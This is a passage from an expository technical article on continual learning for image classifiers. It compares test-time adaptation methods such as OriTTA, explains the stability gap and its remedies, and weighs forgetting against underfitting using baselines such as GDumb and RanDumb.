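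| Method | ResNet-50, restarts | ResNet-50, no restarts | Transformer, restarts | Transformer, no restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1% | 1.3% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 27.3% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 40.8% | 65.6% | 62.9% |

SAR, from 2023, filters images and favours weights at which small changes don't raise the loss much. ReCAP is an entropy method from 2025.

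On the ResNet, every method loses accuracy without restarts, but OriTTA loses only about nine points. Good results early in the stream do not predict which methods will collapse. ReCAP beat OriTTA on the second type of damage (49.3% to 43.8%) and the third (48.4% to 38.4%), but had fallen to 3.5% by the fifth.

The type of network matters as much as the method. TENT collapsed almost completely on the ResNet but lost only three points on the transformer. OriTTA's lead over the next-best method there was about one point. But EATA's accuracy on the transformer fell to 9.1% when the images came in runs of one class and the network never restarted.

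The ResNet comparison may favor OriTTA somewhat. Hwang and colleagues chose OriTTA's constants using the same network and dataset, then kept them for the other combinations. They also ran EATA without its term against forgetting, which requires clean images from the original training set. Earlier results suggest the term makes little difference on damaged images at ordinary batch sizes, but it might help more on a long stream without restarts. The comparison has no row for an unadapted ResNet, so it doesn't show how much accuracy adaptation added.

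OriTTA also led on CIFAR-100-C, where its settings had not been tuned. Its accuracy was 62.2% with restarts and 58.8% without, compared with 54.5% and 29.2% for EATA, the best of the other methods on shuffled images.

Averages over a few runs can hide a risk of complete failure. The researchers therefore repeated the fog test 100 times with the ResNet, each time with a different random order, and counted a run as collapsed if its accuracy fell below 5%:

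| Method | Average accuracy | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| TENT | 1.5% | 100 |
| SaTeen | 23.6% | 62 |
| DeYO | 21.0% | 66 |
| ReCAP | 39.2% | 33 |
| SAR | 33.2% | 0 |
| EATA | 46.2% | 0 |
| OriTTA | 59.0% | 0 |

DeYO (2024) and SaTeen (2026) are entropy methods. ReCAP averaged 39.2%, but almost none of its runs scored near that average, because a third failed and the rest did much better. OriTTA did not collapse in any of 100 runs, which is strong evidence that it rarely collapses on this stream, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. On the full stream without restarts, OriTTA's own detector fired about five times per run, so collapse can still begin.

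Small batch size isn't the main cause of these failures. With restarts, OriTTA's accuracy on the shuffled ResNet stream varied by no more than 0.8 points between batch sizes of 1 and 64, and DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen gained little from larger batches. On a powerful graphics processor, OriTTA took 5.4 hours to process all 750,000 images (about 26 milliseconds each), compared with 1.3 hours (about 6 milliseconds each) without adaptation. Its memory of 1,000 images would take up roughly 150 megabytes uncompressed.

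### What do the memory and the resets contribute?

Most of OriTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C comes from the loss that moves each reliable image toward its class direction. Without it, accuracy falls by 14 points. Removing the alignment loss, so that the program no longer trains on the memory, has a much smaller effect there. It matters more on CIFAR-10-C, where a class can be absent for thousands of images:

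| Stream, one class after another | Images in each run | With alignment loss | Without it | Resets with it | Resets without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50 | 49.0% | 48.2% | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 61.7% | 60.3% | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 1,000 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.5 | 37.1 |

The reset figures are averages for a full pass through all 15 types of damage, with a restart at each change. The three streams also differ in their networks and numbers of classes, so the length of the runs may not explain the whole trend. But the CIFAR-10-C result shows that resets can't replace the memory's role in training. Without the alignment loss, the network collapsed and recovered about every 4,000 images, and its accuracy still fell by eight points. The drop was largest where the original network was weakest. It was 13 to 22 points on images with noise, while on snow, where the original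 network already did well, frequent resets caused no drop.

In the ImageNet-C tests with restarts, the detector never fired, so resets contributed nothing to OriTTA's 49.6%. To measure how much resets help on a longer stream, Hwang and colleagues added the detector and its memory to SAR. On the ResNet stream with runs of one class and no restarts, SAR's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.5%.

SAR already had its own reset rule, which triggered about 9,000 times per run. In these tests, it restored the weights saved at the start of the current type of image damage, when the network had often already begun to fail. The replacement rule restored the original weights and triggered only three times. The gain therefore comes both from restoring the original weights and from better detecting when a reset is needed.

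Even restoring the original weights on a fixed schedule helps a great deal. On the same stream, EATA reached 7.6% by itself and 28.6% with a reset every 64,000 images. This simple method, called RDumb, is a useful baseline for testing any claim that a complicated method prevents collapse.

### What has to be true for adaptation to work

All these methods assume that the set of classes stays the same. If electric scooters appear in a stream and the network has no class for them, it may confidently label them as bicycles. OriTTA would then store a scooter as its example of a bicycle and train the network to keep classifying it as one. A fixed classifier also can't help if the meaning of a class changes. OriTTA assumes that fog or noise moves an image's feature while the original boundaries between classes remain correct. Hwang and colleagues tested this only with artificial damage to photographs,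 not with natural changes or video.

Adaptation can also do harm when there is little to adapt to. The OASIS study tested the network on images of ordinary daytime streets in different European cities. Continuously adapting with pseudo-labels lowered the score by 17.4%, and adding resets only returned it to its starting level.

The most important condition is a good original network, since it makes the first predictions and resets return to its weights. The network used for the ACDC results was trained on game images with random changes to colour, brightness and contrast. Before adaptation, it scored 33.6% on ACDC, while a network trained without those changes scored 29.5%. Adaptation with pseudo-labels and resets raised the weaker network's score to 32.4%, still below the stronger network's score without adaptation.

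## Why can accuracy collapse for a while even when the final score looks good?

A network's accuracy on old classes can fall sharply just after new ones arrive and recover before the next scheduled test. This temporary drop is called the stability gap. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) identified it in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* by testing networks after every update. Researchers had usually tested only after training on each group of classes, which hid the drop.

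De Lange and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet's 100 classes in 20 groups of five, using plain replay. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy each earlier group reached after the network had learned it. These lows, which could occur at different times for different groups, averaged 0.5%. Random guessing among 100 classes would get 1% right, so at the worst moment for a typical group, the network recognised almost none of its images. Testing only every 100 updates made the problem look milder, with an average low of 3.1%.

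The gap also appears when the classes stay the same. In another test, the network learned three versions of a set of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. Increasing the rotation between versions from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 points, but the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. All three versions had the same ten classes, so a bias toward new classes cannot explain this drop.

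### Measures that reveal the drop

Suppose a network has learned one group of classes and a second group arrives:

| Updates since the second group arrived | Accuracy on old classes | Accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 100 | 65% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 90% |

The final average accuracy is 84% and forgetting is only two points, but accuracy on the old classes falls from 80% to a low of 35%, a drop of 45 points. Some papers divide this drop by the starting accuracy, which gives 45 / 80 = 56%. De Lange and colleagues also define a worst-case accuracy, which combines the lowest accuracy on old groups with the current accuracy on the new one, giving (35 + 90) / 2 = 62.5% here.

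Online accuracy is the share of incoming images that the network classifies correctly before it trains on them. It measures how well the network serves its users during the stream, but it may not reflect forgetting at all if old classes don't return. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) trained a network without replay on pairs of handwritten digits. Its online accuracy was 91.3%, but its accuracy on all the digits seen so far averaged only 43.0% over the stream.

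Testing after every update is mainly a research tool because it takes so much computation. De Lange and colleagues used up to 1,000 test images per group, so at a batch size of one, testing would take far more computation than training.

### Why storing everything doesn't prevent it

The two-image example shows how the gap arises. The model has already learned image $A$ and now trains on $A$ and $B$ together, with the same learning rate of 0.5. There are no other images, so the loss includes everything the model should remember.

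| Joint steps | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.87 |
| 20 | 0.99 | −0.98 |

If we tested the network only before the first step and after the twentieth, we would see almost no change on $A$, even though the network's output on $A$ fell to 0.25 in between. As with replay, the loss on $A$ has no gradient until the output on $A$ has changed, so the first step depends entirely on $B$.

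De Lange and colleagues give the same explanation for real networks. They measured the gradients of stored digit images just after new classes arrived and found them close to zero. Replay therefore preserves old knowledge at least partly by relearning it. The explanation also covers distillation and penalties on weight changes, because both start at zero when a new group arrives. Experiments confirmed that Learning without Forgetting and elastic weight consolidation also have a stability gap.

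Large steps make the drop deeper, but they are not its only cause. In the example, the output on $A$ would fall to 0.59 even with infinitely small steps. The straight route to (−1, 2) described earlier would keep it at 1, but gradient descent doesn't take that route because another direction lowers the total loss faster at first.

In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven found that replay and regularisation methods would still have a stability gap, a temporary drop in accuracy on earlier data, even if they matched the loss over all past and present data perfectly. Better memories can improve the loss that the program minimises, but removing the gap also requires changing the way the program minimises it.

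The problem also occurs outside image classification. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (November 2026) tested four algorithms that learn to balance a pole through trial and error. Performance dropped sharply on earlier versions of the task for all four, even though they kept training on every version. For two of the algorithms, moving the weights in a straight line from their values before learning a new version to their values afterward would have kept performance nearly steady.

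### Introducing new images gradually

One remedy is to give new images little weight at first. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) raise the weight of a new group's loss from zero over a fixed number of steps. In the two-image example, if the loss on $B$ has a tenth of its full weight at the first step and gains another tenth at each step after that, the lowest output on $A$ is 0.73 instead of 0.25. But after ten steps the output on $B$ is only −0.68, compared with −0.87 under ordinary joint training.

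Patil and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, introducing two new classes at a time, and found that accuracy dropped substantially less than when new images received their full weight immediately. But the program has to know when the stream changes, and raising that weight too slowly delays learning. In related tests where only the current task mattered, keeping the old loss active throughout training considerably lowered accuracy.

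### Changing the optimiser

Momentum can deepen the temporary drop in accuracy, because the weights can overshoot when new classes suddenly change the gradient. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, compared optimisers with and without momentum and proposed one of their own. They trained with each optimiser on all the data seen so far, so a lack of old examples could not have caused the drop.

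Their optimiser multiplies the network's weights $w$ by a gain $g$ before using them. After each step, the gain changes to

$$g \leftarrow \gamma g + (1-\gamma)g_0 + \eta_g H$$

where $H$ is the average entropy of the network's predictions, $g_0$ is the normal gain, $\gamma$ controls how slowly the gain returns to normal, and $\eta_g$ sets how strongly it responds to uncertainty. New classes make the predictions less certain, so the gain rises and then falls as the network learns them. The idea comes from noradrenaline, which temporarily makes neurons more responsive when an animal meets something unexpected.

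The table gives the average depth of the drop as a percentage of the earlier accuracy:

| Optimiser | CIFAR-10, two classes at a time | Mini-ImageNet | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 42.5% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Adam | 31.0% | 38.4% | 9.2% |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 24.1% | 33.2% | 5.3% |
| Gain modulation | 13.4% | 30.0% | 5.4% |

On CIFAR-10, removing momentum accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement over ordinary momentum. Gain modulation adds further improvement on CIFAR-10 but none on rotated digits. It also still learns quickly, finishing at 48.3% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, compared with 43.0% for gradient descent without momentum.

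It is less clear why the gain helps, since it makes each step larger, which should deepen the drop. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues argue that the gain also flattens the loss as a function of the multiplied weights. When they enlarged the steps in the same way without multiplying the weights, the gap was the largest of any variant they tried on handwritten digits. The benefit therefore seems to come from rescaling the weights as the gain changes.

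### Limiting how far the weights move

STABLE, an optimiser from November 2026, limits how far the weights can move from where they were when a new group arrived. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, add a pull toward the old weights $\theta^*$ to the gradient:

$$\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + 2\lambda(\theta - \theta^*)$$

The program sets a limit on the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. If the distance exceeds this limit, $\lambda$ rises and the pull toward $\theta^*$ gets stronger. Once the distance is back within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the network can learn more freely. A fixed $\lambda$ gave worse results even after tuning.

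The main test used ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The network learned the classes in 100 groups of two, without replay. Li and colleagues froze a pretrained vision transformer and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. Final accuracy was 0.66% with Adam and 73.12% with STABLE, close to the 79.85% from training on all the classes together.

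That comparison overstates what STABLE would usually add, because Adam's result was close to random guessing. When Li and colleagues trained a different kind of small module on the same stream, Adam reached 68.01% and STABLE 72.99%. The classifier compares features with class averages, and the program can't recompute the old averages without old images. Limiting drift would protect the features and also keep those averages usable.

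The study measured final accuracy and forgetting, but not how far accuracy fell temporarily. The weights typically moved beyond the budget just after a new group arrived and then returned, so accuracy on earlier groups could still have dipped. STABLE also needs a signal when each group begins, and its training made 40 passes over each ImageNet-R group. No one has yet shown that it works on a stream that allows only one pass.

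### Replaying without stopping the stream

Some systems alternate between learning from new images and rehearsing old ones offline, so accuracy on the old images can stay low until the next rehearsal. Zhang and colleagues designed a network that rehearses old images while it processes new ones. One of its two rules for hidden units is that only about a tenth of the units in each layer are active for any image.

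The first rule, isolation, protects the processing of the current images. A replay update can change a connection between hidden units only if at least one of the two units is inactive for the whole current batch. The second rule, rotation, keeps every unit that was active for one batch inactive during the next, so that replay can change more connections.

They trained the network on handwritten digits, two at a time, with 1,000 stored images. They measured the gap as the largest drop on earlier digits within 1,000 batches of a new pair arriving:

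| Method | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Isolation and rotation | 1.5 |
| Rotation only | 2.3 |
| Isolation only | 16.9 |
| Neither | 15.9 |
| Periodic offline rehearsal | 38.4 |
| Ordinary network with plain replay | 3.3 |
| Ordinary network with DER++ | 2.0 |

Rotation accounts for nearly all of the reduction, while isolation mainly keeps current predictions steady. Each replay update changed 4.4% of the predictions on the current batch with neither rule in place, and 0.3% with both.

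The large gaps without rotation occurred in an unusual network that learns by rules modelled on the brain. Ordinary networks had small gaps under the same schedule of frequent replay, so the new method's advantage over them is at most about two points. DER++ had a final accuracy 1.5 points higher than the new method's when the networks made five passes over each pair, but 1.6 points lower when they made only one. On CIFAR-10, the new method's final accuracy was two to three points lower than that of both DER++ and ER-ACE.

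Even these small gaps may be underestimates, because Zhang and colleagues tested every 50 batches and could have missed shorter drops. The result is good evidence that frequent replay works better than occasional rehearsal, but training with it took 8.8 minutes on one processor thread, compared with 1.4 minutes for offline rehearsal.

### When the stream does not wait

Most tests pause the stream until the network finishes each update. A camera keeps recording, so a slow method has to skip images or fall further behind. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) included this delay in its comparison. Images arrived as fast as plain replay could train on them, so a method that needed twice as much computation could train on only every second batch. While it trained, an older version of the network classified the images that arrived.

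The experiment used CLOC, a set of 39 million photographs in the order people took them. The network had to predict which of 712 places each photograph came from. Each update used 128 new photographs and 128 from a buffer of 40,000.

| Method | Computation relative to plain replay | Share of batches used | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | all | 20.3% |
| ER-ACE | 1 | all | 19.4% |
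| Learning without Forgetting | 1.33 | three quarters | 18.7% |
| Riemannian Walk | 2 | half | 16.1% |
| PoLRS | 3 | a third | 13.6% |
| MIR | 2.5 | two fifths | 11.9% |
| GSS | 6 | a sixth | 9.1% |

Riemannian Walk penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier, and PoLRS trains three copies of the network to choose a learning rate. Methods that need more computation mostly rank lower. MIR was more than eight points behind plain replay here, although it did about as well in Lin and colleagues' comparison, where the stream paused while each method finished its update.

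Skipped images explain only part of the difference. Ghunaim and colleagues made plain replay skip as many batches as each competing method and spend the extra time on more training steps, and it still outperformed them all. They also slowed the stream so that every method could keep up, again giving plain replay as much computation as the method it was compared with. Plain replay beat GSS by 17 points, MIR by 11 and PoLRS by 9.5. Riemannian Walk appeared better than plain replay on the slow stream only when replay received less computation.

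This test favours methods that adapt quickly, because online accuracy measures how accurate the network's predictions are on the next photographs. Remembering old places better raises the score little unless those places return. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a method adapts to a changing stream than of how well it prevents forgetting.

At batch size one, replaying more stored images can reduce the number of new images the network has time to use. Suppose a device can train on two images in the time between arrivals. If it replays one stored image with each new one, it keeps up. If it replays ten, each update takes as long as 5.5 arrivals, so it trains on only about 18% of the new images. This assumes that training time is proportional to the number of images, but a graphics processor can often process eleven images together in much less than eleven times the time it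 needs for one.

### Fixed budgets in 2026

*DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, November 2026) tested computing budgets so small that even plain replay had to skip images. The budgets ranged from one to three times the computation of a prediction pass over the incoming batch. Plain replay needs six times as much as a prediction pass, so it trained on half of the batches with the largest budget and a sixth with the smallest.

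Their own method, DuoCL, separates fast learning from slow learning. Its classifier keeps running sums instead of taking gradient steps. If $F$ holds the features of a batch and $Y$ marks their correct classes, the program updates

$$G \leftarrow G + F^\top F, \qquad C \leftarrow C + F^\top Y, \qquad W = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}C$$

where $W$ is the classifier and $\lambda$ limits the size of its weights. The sums use features that the network has already computed to make its predictions, so they cost almost nothing extra. Meanwhile, the program trains the feature extractor at fixed intervals on a sample of recent images, and the budget limits the size of that sample. After each such update, it fits a map from old features to new ones and uses it to correct the sums, much as learnable drift compensation corrects prototypes.

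The table gives online accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on CLEAR-100, a set of photographs that follows how 100 visual concepts changed over time:

| Method | CIFAR-100, largest budget | CIFAR-100, smallest | CLEAR-100, largest budget | CLEAR-100, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 28.6% | 19.4% | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| ER-ACE | 24.0% | 17.5% | 76.6% | 62.7% |
| MIR | 8.2% | 4.9% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
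| DuoCL | 36.6% | 36.5% | 84.0% | 83.9% |

Plain replay is not always the best method under a fixed budget. ER-ACE uses the same amount of compute and did better on CLEAR-100, by more than ten points with the smallest budget. Compute-heavy selection again did badly on both streams.

DuoCL's accuracy barely depends on the budget, which suggests that training the feature extractor further adds little in this test. All the methods started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so its features were already useful. In separate tests with a vision transformer, the running sums alone reached 85.6% final accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.8% for DuoCL. Training the extractor helped more when the images changed in quality, adding about four points on CIFAR images with artificial noise or altered contrast.

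The running sums may also help with the stability gap. If the feature extractor stays fixed, they give the same classifier as fitting all the past data together, whatever order the images arrive in. The program computes that classifier directly, so it avoids the harmful first steps that gradient descent takes when new classes arrive. This guarantee no longer holds whenever DuoCL changes the extractor, and Arockiaraj and colleagues did not test old classes after every update.

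## How much of the remaining error is forgetting, and when is forgetting acceptable?

A network that never forgot anything could still do badly on an image stream, because it may not learn much from one pass. Training on a shuffled stream helps separate this problem from forgetting.

### What shuffling the stream reveals

Lin and colleagues included two shuffled baselines in their November 2026 comparison, IID and IID++. The letters stand for "independent and identically distributed", the statistical term for data in random order. The table gives final accuracy, with the largest buffer they tried on each dataset (1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 images):

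| | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class order, no replay | 5.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Shuffled, one pass (IID) | 17.3% | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| Shuffled, extra computation (IID++) | 23.5% | 20.7% | 19.1% |
| Class order, plain replay | 17.6% | 16.5% | 12.7% |
| Class order, DLER | 25.1% | 25.6% | 20.3% |

IID++ comes from Caccia and colleagues, who gave the network trained on shuffled images about as much computation as plain replay uses. On CIFAR-100 this meant 17 trillion arithmetic operations instead of 9 trillion. In their own tests, the extra computation raised accuracy from 19.8% to 28.3% without any additional images.

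Replay also gives a network extra practice, since each step trains on ten stored images as well as ten new ones. On CIFAR-100, plain replay matches IID, but with about twice as much training. It is six points behind IID++, and that gap is a better estimate of how much accuracy is still lost by learning in class order, though it also includes the disadvantage of practising on the same 1,000 images.

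DLER does slightly better than IID++ on CIFAR-100, but it may still forget some of what it learns. The margins of error overlap, and DLER also trains on an altered copy of every image and adds a contrastive loss. A fairer reference would be a network trained on shuffled images with the same copies and loss.

Many passes over the data help far more than removing the remaining forgetting would. Mai and colleagues' offline network reached 49.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 70 passes, more than twice the IID++ result. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (August 2026) reports 75.2% for a full-size ResNet-18 after about 100 passes. The networks and training settings differ, so the gap is approximate. Even so, most of the remaining error on this stream seems to come from learning too little.

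### Are the features or the classifier to blame?

Underfitting, meaning too little learning even from the training data, has been proposed as an explanation before. Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023), compared nine methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, each split into 20 groups of classes. They used a small ResNet-18 with ten new images per batch, and tuned each method's settings on the first four groups. The network took three training steps on each batch of CIFAR-100 and nine on each batch of Tiny ImageNet, with different stored images at each step. Their shuffled baseline also used replay, so it got as much training as plain replay in class order.

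At the end of each group, they froze the feature extractor and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using all the training images seen so far. This test, called linear probing, measures how useful the features are apart from the classifier that the network learned on the stream. The final results were:

| | CIFAR-100, original classifier | CIFAR-100, new classifier | Tiny ImageNet, original classifier | Tiny ImageNet, new classifier |
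|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with replay | 35.3% | 45.8% | 26.5% | 34.3% |
| Class order, plain replay | 28.2% | 44.9% | 21.2% | 35.6% |
| Class order, A-GEM | 3.1% | 18.7% | 2.6% | 23.3% |

With a new classifier, plain replay's features were about as useful as those from the shuffled stream, so the seven-point gap on CIFAR-100 came mostly from the original classifier. But a new classifier also added more than ten points on the shuffled stream. Much of the classifier's error therefore had nothing to do with class order. A-GEM's features were much worse, so replay had improved the network's features as well as its classifier.

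Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues also addressed a flaw in the usual forgetting score, which rises partly because the network has to choose among more classes as the stream goes on. Their alternative score keeps the set of possible answers fixed. For example, even at the end of the stream, the network is tested on the first 20 classes with only those 20 as possible answers. Forgetting increased throughout the stream by the usual score, but the alternative showed that most methods got better at distinguishing old classes as training continued. The researchers attribute this improvement to underfitting, since a network that has barely learned a class can still benefit from more training.

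The alternative score is also incomplete. The test removes newer classes from the choices, so it doesn't count errors where the network mistakes an old image for a newer class. The score therefore leaves out most of the recency bias that makes the network fail in use.

Plain replay also improved with more practice. With 8,000 stored images, replaying 118 per step instead of ten raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 34.9% to 43.0%, matching SCR, which already replayed 118. The study also found instability, but steadier methods did not necessarily finish with higher accuracy. SCR's worst-case accuracy was 20.3%, compared with 11.6% for MIR, yet SCR finished at 28.3% and MIR at 29.4%.

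*Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses "ignorance" to mean learning too little in one pass. On a shuffled CIFAR-100 stream, a network that started from random weights stayed below 10% accuracy. Adding replay, contrastive learning and distillation raised this toward 20% but took longer. On CIFAR-10, taking extra training steps on the new images worked about as well for the same delay.

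They also derived an upper limit on the total error:

$$\text{error} \le \text{training error} + \sum_t \frac{\lambda K^2}{n_t} + \sum_t \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,Q_{t-1})}{\lambda} + \text{constant}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of images the network has time to train on in group $t$, $K$ is the largest possible loss, $Q_t$ describes the probable weights after that group, and $\lambda$ is any positive number. A slow method may lower the training error but raise the second term, because it has to skip images. The limit applies only to how well the network does on each group just after learning it, so it does not cover later forgetting.

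The "myopia" in the paper's title is a different problem from forgetting. A network pretrained on ImageNet learned CIFAR-10 in groups, and its precision on cars fell from 0.95 to almost zero while it learned the group that contained trucks. Wang and colleagues argue that the network may not have forgotten anything, because the features that distinguished cars from earlier classes, such as their general shape, might never have been enough to distinguish cars from trucks.

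Some researchers argue that real forgetting should be gradual, but the stability gap shows that it can be abrupt. Recency bias could also make a network mistake old classes for new ones, even if its features were good enough to tell them apart. In their tests, a classifier that used class averages was less biased toward new classes than the trained classifier, so at least part of the bias came from the trained classifier.

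### Would perfect memory be enough?

A network might need to train on images together to learn what they have in common. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* tested this by dividing CIFAR-100 at random into four equal parts. Each part contained all 100 classes, so neither new classes nor recency bias could affect the result. The network trained on one part at a time, making about 100 passes over each.

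To imitate perfect memory, the researchers saved a copy of the feature extractor after each part and combined the features from all four copies. They evaluated every version by linear probing:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One part at a time | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| One part at a time, with all saved copies | 70.4% | 80.6% |
| Each new part together with all earlier ones | 74.3% | 82.8% |
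| Everything at once | 75.2% | 83.7% |

On CIFAR-100, saving the copies recovered about six points, which the study counts as forgetting. Training on old and new parts together added another four, which the study attributes to "co-observation", the benefit of seeing the images together. The remaining point comes from loss of plasticity, a reduced ability to learn after earlier training.

A test on handwritten digits suggests why perfect memory isn't enough. The network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, then to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The researchers then tested whether it could tell odd from even in noisy images. The saved copies helped, but joint training helped more. Only joint training covered both tasks at once, which encouraged the network to find features that suited both.

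Replay can provide some of this benefit if the buffer is large. On ImageNet-100, storing 12,500 images from each part gave 81.3%, slightly better than the saved copies, while storing 1,250 gave 79.4%. Distillation without stored images gave 79.9%. Its loss preserves old outputs but does not give the network new comparisons between old and new images.

The effect could be larger in a class-incremental stream, where the network has to distinguish classes that never appeared together. This experiment did not test such a stream, and its networks made many passes over each part. The saved copies are also an imperfect substitute for a network that never forgets, because each began from weights that had already lost some earlier learning. Copies trained with distillation, which forget less, produced almost the same result, so that earlier loss probably explains little of the gap.

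### Simple baselines that challenge continual learning

If networks learn so little from a single pass, a method that discards most of the stream might do as well. Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania tested this idea in 2020 with GDumb, which fills a buffer with equal numbers of images from each class and trains a new network on only that buffer, for as many passes as needed.

Caccia and colleagues compared it with replay on CIFAR-10, with data augmentation for all three methods:

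| Method | 50 stored images | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 28.4% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| ER-ACE | 35.1% | 43.4% | 53.7% |
| GDumb | 35.0% | 45.8% | 61.3% |

One paper states that GDumb's advantage over plain replay disappears when both use augmentation, but its own results show GDumb still ahead at every buffer size. By making many passes over 1,000 stored images, 2% of the training set, GDumb almost matched the 62.7% accuracy of a network that made one shuffled pass over the whole set without augmentation. GDumb's training took about 100 times as much computation.

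GDumb's success shows that the other methods gained surprisingly little from the images they didn't store. It doesn't show that learned features are useless, because GDumb learns features too. The result depends on the stream and the training settings. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues found that GDumb reached 18.5% accuracy, compared with 28.2% for plain replay. GDumb also has to train a network from scratch before it can make a prediction, which would be impractical after every new image.

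Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, removed feature learning altogether. Their method, RanDumb, converts an image's pixels $x$ into about 25,000 fixed features:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\big[\cos(\omega_1\cdot x),\, \sin(\omega_1\cdot x),\, \ldots,\, \cos(\omega_D\cdot x),\, \sin(\omega_D\cdot x)\big]$$

The program draws the vectors $\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_D$ at random before the stream begins and never changes them. Images with similar pixels get similar features. RanDumb then classifies the features with class averages and a shared covariance matrix, as SLDA does, so learning a new class cannot erase an old one.

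The table compares RanDumb with ordinary networks when the classes arrived one at a time:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, 500 stored images | 40.6% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| RanDumb, no stored images | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Network, one shuffled pass | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

Linear probing suggests that the problem in online continual learning is the classifier, although Prabhu and colleagues conclude that the features are poor. In the 2023 evaluation, a linear probe on features learned with plain replay reached 44.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 28.6% for RanDumb, which uses random features. The comparison is rough because the replay network had 2,000 stored images and took three training steps per batch, but it suggests that learned features can be much better than random ones.

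RanDumb's results also show how much its classifier contributes. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 12.0% without the covariance matrix. With the matrix but raw pixels instead of random features, it reached 19.0%.

RanDumb stores no images, but it can use more memory than storing them would. With 25,000 features, its covariance matrix has 625 million entries, which take 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. The whole CIFAR-100 training set takes about 0.15 gigabytes. With 1,000 features, the matrix takes 4 megabytes, but accuracy falls by seven points.

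Some trained networks beat RanDumb. In Michel and colleagues' tests, momentum distillation reached 38.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images. RanDumb is still a useful check, because a method that learns features should be able to outperform one that doesn't.

### What a frozen network cannot learn

Pretrained features make a stronger baseline than random ones. Prabhu and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, froze it, and fitted the same kind of classifier in a single pass. The stream started with two classes and then added one at a time. They compared the results with joint training on all the classes:

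| Dataset | Frozen network | Joint training | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 88.5% | 91.1% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.8% | 93.8% | 7.0 |
| Car models | 67.1% | 86.9% | 19.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9% | 86.6% | 21.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 42.2% | 70.8% | 28.6 |

On CIFAR-100 the frozen network did better than the ResNet-18 trained from random weights for about 100 passes. Most of the frozen network's knowledge came from pretraining, though, so its high score is weak evidence that a system can learn something new from a stream. ImageNet-21K includes many kinds of animals and objects, so the network may have already learned features for much of what the tests contained.

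The larger gaps support the main objection to frozen networks, that they cannot learn new features. If a network gives two car models the same feature, no classifier that relies on that feature can tell them apart, however many labelled examples arrive. ImageNet-A is an especially hard test because it was built from photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks got wrong.

However, letting the network change does not always improve accuracy. SLCA, a method that slowly trains the pretrained network along with its classifier, reached 18.2% on car models, compared with 67.1% for the frozen network. On CIFAR-100, both reached 86.8%.

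More recent results show a smaller difference between freezing a pretrained feature extractor and training it further. In the DuoCL tests, further training helped slightly, and it helped more when the images changed in quality. Freezing is therefore a good starting point when a pretrained network is available, and the case for further training depends on how much the new images differ from the old ones.

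### When should old knowledge go?

Preventing forgetting can do harm if the old answers are no longer right. Cossu and colleagues distinguish changes that extend what a network has learned from changes that contradict it. If the child with the toy robot makes a new friend, the robot has to add a name and keep the others. If a friend changes her name, the robot should stop using the old one.
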